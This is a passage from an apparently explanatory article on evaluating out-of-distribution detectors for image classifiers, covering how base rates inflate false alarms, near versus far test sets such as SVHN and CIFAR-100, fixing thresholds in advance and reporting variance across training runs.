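Even with almost perfect detection of house numbers, about five in six alarms are false. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag only about 1% of familiar pictures while still catching as many house numbers. If 10% of the inputs were house numbers, 68% of the alarms would be correct at the original threshold.

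The check reduces the share of unseen inputs among accepted pictures from 1% to 0.03% if those inputs are house numbers, but only to 0.76% if they are CIFAR-100 pictures. In the second case, a user who trusts every accepted picture is hardly safer than without the check.

### A more convincing test

A convincing test would use several near and several far sets and report each one separately, since an average can hide a near-total failure on one of them. SVHN can be one of the far sets. The test should also report the false-alarm rate on familiar classes in other styles. Near sets remain difficult for ordinary classifiers too. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, every combination of supervised classifier and detector accepted most of the unseen pictures at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones.

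The training outliers should not share classes with the unseen test images, and ideally they should come from a different source. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) describes an optional step that uses 5,000 SVHN test pictures as outliers to calibrate a detector, and evaluates the detector on the other 21,032. With this step, the result shows how well the detector recognises new pictures of house numbers after training on others.

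Developers should fix the threshold in advance, using only held-out familiar pictures, and then apply it to every unseen set. They should take the same care with other settings. Lee and colleagues tuned theirs on 1,000 images from each unseen set, while Roady and colleagues used random noise to avoid favouring the sets in their evaluation.

Finally, the test should cover several training runs and report how much the results vary. Thulasidasan and colleagues' false-alarm rate for CIFAR-100 against SVHN had a standard deviation of 12 points over five runs. The detector flagged 48% of the clean simulated images with one of the radar networks and 92% with another, although the networks differed only in their starting weights.
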